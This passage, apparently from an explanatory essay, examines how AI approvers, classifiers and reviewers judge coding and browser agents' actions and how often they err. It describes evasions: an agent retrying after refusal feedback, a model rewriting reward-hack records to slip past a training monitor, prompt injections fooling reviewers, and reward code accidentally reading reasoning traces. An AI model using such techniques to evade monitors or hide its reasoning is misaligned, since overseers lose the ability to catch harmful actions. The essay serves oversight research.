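| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
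| A second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the most effective safeguards also removed many helpful corrections. But the warning removed 72 per cent of the harmful reversals and 60 per cent of the helpful ones, so it made the judge somewhat more selective. For a judge that is right 90 times in 100, a note that always contradicts it reduces the number of correct verdicts by about 13 per 100 without the warning and about 3 with it. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter.

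These experiments compared separate runs with and without the note, so no judge gave a verdict and then read a note that contradicted it. The closest test of that order is by Luo and colleagues, whose code reviewers found slightly more problems when they looked at the code before opening the agent's record. The experiment did not measure how often reviewers changed their minds.

A system could make such reversals visible by saving the first verdict before showing the agent's message. It could then accept a change only if the approver named a new fact that a checker had confirmed. In the database example, the approver could change a refusal to an approval by citing "The accounts department has its own copy", once someone had found the copy, but not by citing "The agent seems confident that nobody needs it". Brown and colleagues did not test this rule, but it targets the reversals they found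 most often in the Claude judges, which came without new evidence.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

One objection to all these designs is that a second model may share the agent's blind spots. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models' mistakes, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the researchers thought switching to a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

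Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 steps, and a checker misses one mistake in five. If the checker's misses are unrelated to why the agent went wrong, 2 mistakes get through, and a second such checker reduces this to 0.4. But suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from a belief that both checkers share, so both always miss those mistakes and still miss one in five of the rest. One checker then lets through 6 mistakes, and the second only reduces this to 5.2.

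Setia and colleagues' counts show overlap of this kind. On OS-Harm, the judge with the record missed 20 of the 61 harms and the judge with tools missed 22. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 7 in common, but they had 14. Giving the same model different evidence therefore did not make its errors independent. The shared model may not explain all of the overlap, because some harms are hard for any judge to see.

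This limits what an approver can learn from disagreement. Setia and colleagues suggest escalating a case when the two judges disagree. On OS-Harm, this would send 24 of the 147 runs to a person. The judges would still be wrong about 19 of the other 123 runs, and 14 of those errors would be harms that both missed.

The best safeguard against assumptions that an agent and its checker share is to use sources that don't depend on a model's beliefs, such as a database log or the accounts department. But a checker that shares the agent's assumption that ninety days is long enough can read the log correctly and still not consult the accountants. Fixed requirements, such as a full year of records, help because they apply even when neither model detects a problem. Designers can also test a checker on cases where they know the agent went wrong, and count how many of those mistakes it catches instead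 of relying on its overall accuracy.

### When the predictor knows more than the approver

An approver who can't foresee the effects of a step may consult a better forecaster, such as a research team, a prediction market or a stronger model. The agent can then learn plans that the approver couldn't have evaluated alone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this also creates a principal-agent problem, in which someone relies on a better-informed party whose interests may differ. Here the approver has to trust the predictor's forecast, which is itself a kind of justification.

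In their loan example, traders forecast a high score but leave out how the agent would get it, partly because of the question they are asked. Traders who are forecasting the agent's score have no reason to object to a bad way of achieving it. Asking "Will this clean-up get a good rating?" about the database could cause the same problem. A better question is "Will anyone need data from this table in the next thirteen months?", because it is about the consequence that the approver cares about.

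A question like that also lets the company test the predictor. The company can collect forecasts about tables it has decided to keep, wait thirteen months and see which tables anyone used. The results would show how far to trust the predictor's later forecasts, and MONA's rule would still hold as long as nobody used the results to revise the agent's past ratings. The predictor should be rewarded for accuracy, because rewarding it for being believed would give it the same incentive to persuade that the agent has.

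A predictor that has been accurate about kept tables may be less accurate about the tables that the agent is most likely to try to delete, which could differ from the rest. It could also answer honestly when it expects someone to check and mislead the approver otherwise. The company could keep a random sample of the tables that the predictor labeled safe to delete, without telling it which ones, and see whether anyone uses them.

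## What approval systems in use show their approvers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each built a model that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions before they take effect, and each company has described what its model reads. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run programs, while Google's agent operates the Chrome browser.

### What each approver reads

Claude Code can ask the user before it runs a command or leave the decision to a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the second arrangement. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as commands and web requests. The system removes the agent's own messages, the descriptions the agent attaches to tool calls, and all tool output. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, need no approval.

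Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use, and it needs approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in a version from May 2026, describes a second Codex agent that can give this approval. The reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact approval request, but it doesn't see the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up for itself without changing anything, but rarely does.

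In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping basket. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only "metadata" about the action. Google Cloud describes the critic in the same terms.

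| Text | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Shown | Shown | Used as the standard for judging |
| The proposed action | Shown | Shown | Metadata only |
| The agent's messages | Removed | Shown | Not stated |
| The agent's reasoning trace | Removed | Removed | Not stated |
| What tools or web pages returned | Removed | Relevant parts shown | No unfiltered web content |

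Anthropic withholds the agent's justification from the classifier in Claude Code, while OpenAI shows it to the reviewer in Codex and withholds only the trace. If the database agent ran in Claude Code, the classifier would read "free up storage in the orders database" and `DROP TABLE orders_2019;`. In Codex, the reviewer might also read the agent's justification, "Nothing has read this table for ninety days", and the access log lines the agent had looked at.

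Some of the agent's words may still reach Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic doesn't mention removing comments from commands, so a note such as `-- unused, checked with accounts` could get through. The classifier's instructions to judge an action by its real effect and not its wording offer some protection. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script.

Claude Code can also hand part of a task to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so an order to delete `orders_2019` would look as if it came from the user. Anthropic has the classifier check the instruction at handover, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

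### The reasons for removing text

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool outputs to protect the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page in the hope that a model will follow them.

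Removing the outputs hides some evidence from the classifier. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against injections.

Google also gives prompt injection as its reason. Parker writes that web content can't poison the critic directly, and that approving or rejecting actions is simple enough to do with less context. But the planning model has read the web page, so its explanation could repeat an attacker's text. It's unclear whether that text could reach the critic, because Parker doesn't define what counts as metadata.

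*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why Codex needs a separate reviewer. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The same pressure could affect the updates the agent writes, yet the reviewer reads them. OpenAI doesn't explain in its documentation why it shows the reviewer these updates but not the hidden reasoning. With the updates and tool outputs, the reviewer can see where a name like "job abc123" came from.

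Anthropic is the only one of the three to report trying other inputs, though it gives no figures. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic suggests that a longer record is harder to read and that the agent's framing can influence the decision, but the comparison can't separate these two causes. It also can't isolate the effect of the messages, because they were added together with the tool outputs. Since the set contained only actions that the classifier should refuse, the test couldn't have detected a rise in false refusals, which studies of other judges found to be the main effect of withholding an agent's words.

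Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. This gave the fewest false approvals, but the classifier blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. An approver therefore needs to know the task, even if it never reads the agent's justification for an action.

### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates, but Parker gives none for Chrome's critic.

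| Approver | Test | Cases | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 52 | 17% | |
| Claude Code | Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Codex | Requests that OpenAI's users had approved | Not published | | 0.9% |
| Codex | Invented actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Not published | 9.7% | |
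| Codex | Invented prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% | |

The 17 per cent is about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Withholding the agent's prose can't prevent this mistake, because it comes from misreading the user's words.

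The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone wrongly refuses 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls and wrongly approves 6.6 per cent of the real dangerous actions. Adding the second stage reduces false refusals to 0.4 per cent but raises false approvals to 17 per cent.

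Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would wrongly refuse about 8,500 harmless actions and let through 7 dangerous ones. Both stages together would wrongly refuse about 400 and let through about 17. The second stage is worth having unless one false approval is as bad as about 780 false refusals. Losing a production database could well be that bad, since a false refusal usually leads only to another attempt. Even with both stages, about five in six refused actions would be harmless.

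The Codex figures come from different tests, so they don't show which approver is better. OpenAI counted a refusal as an error if a user had approved the request, but Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands without fully understanding them. Some of those refusals may therefore have been right. The 0.7 per cent miss rate for prompt injections covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including the other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, raises the rate to 9.8 per cent, though the researchers say that most of the extra misses weren't serious.

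Error rates also depend on which actions a company counts. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720, which is about 1 per cent of the actions it reviewed but 0.07 per cent of all actions.

### What happens after a refusal

Both Claude Code and Codex tell the agent why they refused an action. This often helps it find a safer way to continue, as it did after 4 of the 7 refusals in OpenAI's snapshot. But the agent also learns what the approver objects to and can try again. In Codex, it can change both the action and the argument the approver sees, whereas Claude Code's classifier would see only the new action.

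Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of how much such feedback can help. Mythos Preview rewrote records of reward hacks to make them harder for a monitor used during training to detect. With one attempt at each record, it reduced detection, but never below the level at which Anthropic would treat the hack as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and able to read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 per cent of the hacks below that level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard for the monitor, since it doesn't train models against that monitor.

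Agents in use get fewer tries. Claude Code stops and asks the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Even so, people and AI systems that attacked Codex's reviewer found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't approved.

### People who click "approve"

Companies that withhold an agent's prose from a classifier are usually using the classifier to replace a person who clicks a button. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier refused 937 of them (89 per cent).

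The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The experiment didn't measure how often they refused harmless commands. It also didn't vary whether anyone read the agent's justification, so the classifier's lead isn't evidence for withholding the justification.

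The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having both check each command would have raised the total caught from 89 to 89.6 per cent. A careful expert might catch more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

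Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Adding facts the agent did not write

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information from sources other than the agent's account. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the system shows the classifier the current state of the code repository. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These checks resemble separate verification, except that the system selects which facts to provide instead of testing the agent's claims.

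The changes followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic. Among others that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. At those rates, a classifier that had missed 12 in 100 attacks would now miss about 8.

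Anthropic added new rules as well as new facts, so the improvement can't be credited to the facts alone. It also gives no new false refusal rate, so we can't rule out that the classifier catches more attacks only because it became stricter.

### Two products under the same attacks

In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded.

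The results don't establish that Codex's reviewer does worse because it reads tool outputs, where injections hide. Even with no approver, the attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code's safeguards therefore had almost nothing left to stop, while OpenAI's review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against its model. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. To learn whether reading tool outputs makes an approver easier to fool, someone would have to test the same product with the outputs shown to its approver and with them hidden.

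### What the reward code reads during training

Blocking a deployed model's action doesn't change the model, but a reward during training does, so developers have to decide separately what the reward code can read.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised against strong training pressure on reasoning traces, because it can teach a model to hide its intent. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does let other models read it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI therefore keeps hidden reasoning from the approver in Codex but uses it for monitoring.

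A rule of this kind can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic also avoids training models against monitors that read their reasoning, but it disclosed in its risk update that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical computer use, office work and a small part of science and mathematics. The error also affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the written examples that Mythos Preview learned to imitate had also passed through filters that could read the reasoning in them.

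Even where the reasoning was visible, the reward didn't necessarily depend on it. Code that only checks whether a file exists gives the same score whatever the model's reasoning was. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score text by how good it seems, so it could easily have affected their scores.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. Anthropic found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. That test can't show whether the model had learned to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace shows all of its reasoning.

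Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed out that an earlier, separate error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training, in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't yet decided whether to prevent it.

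Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random examples of the reward code's inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes were affected, the chance of picking 100 clean ones is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a sample affected by the smaller error. Redwood also proposed an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a training record and checks whether the reward changes.

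Even reward code that never sees the reasoning may influence it. One contributor to Redwood's post guesses that the accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces. The models don't separate thinking sharply from answering and sometimes think in the answer, so pressure on the answer may carry over to the trace.

Graders also have to read the answer, and a model can use it to persuade them. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor caught about 90 per cent. The hacks it didn't reliably catch included one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Hiding the reasoning trace from that grader would not have helped, because the confident claim was in the answer.
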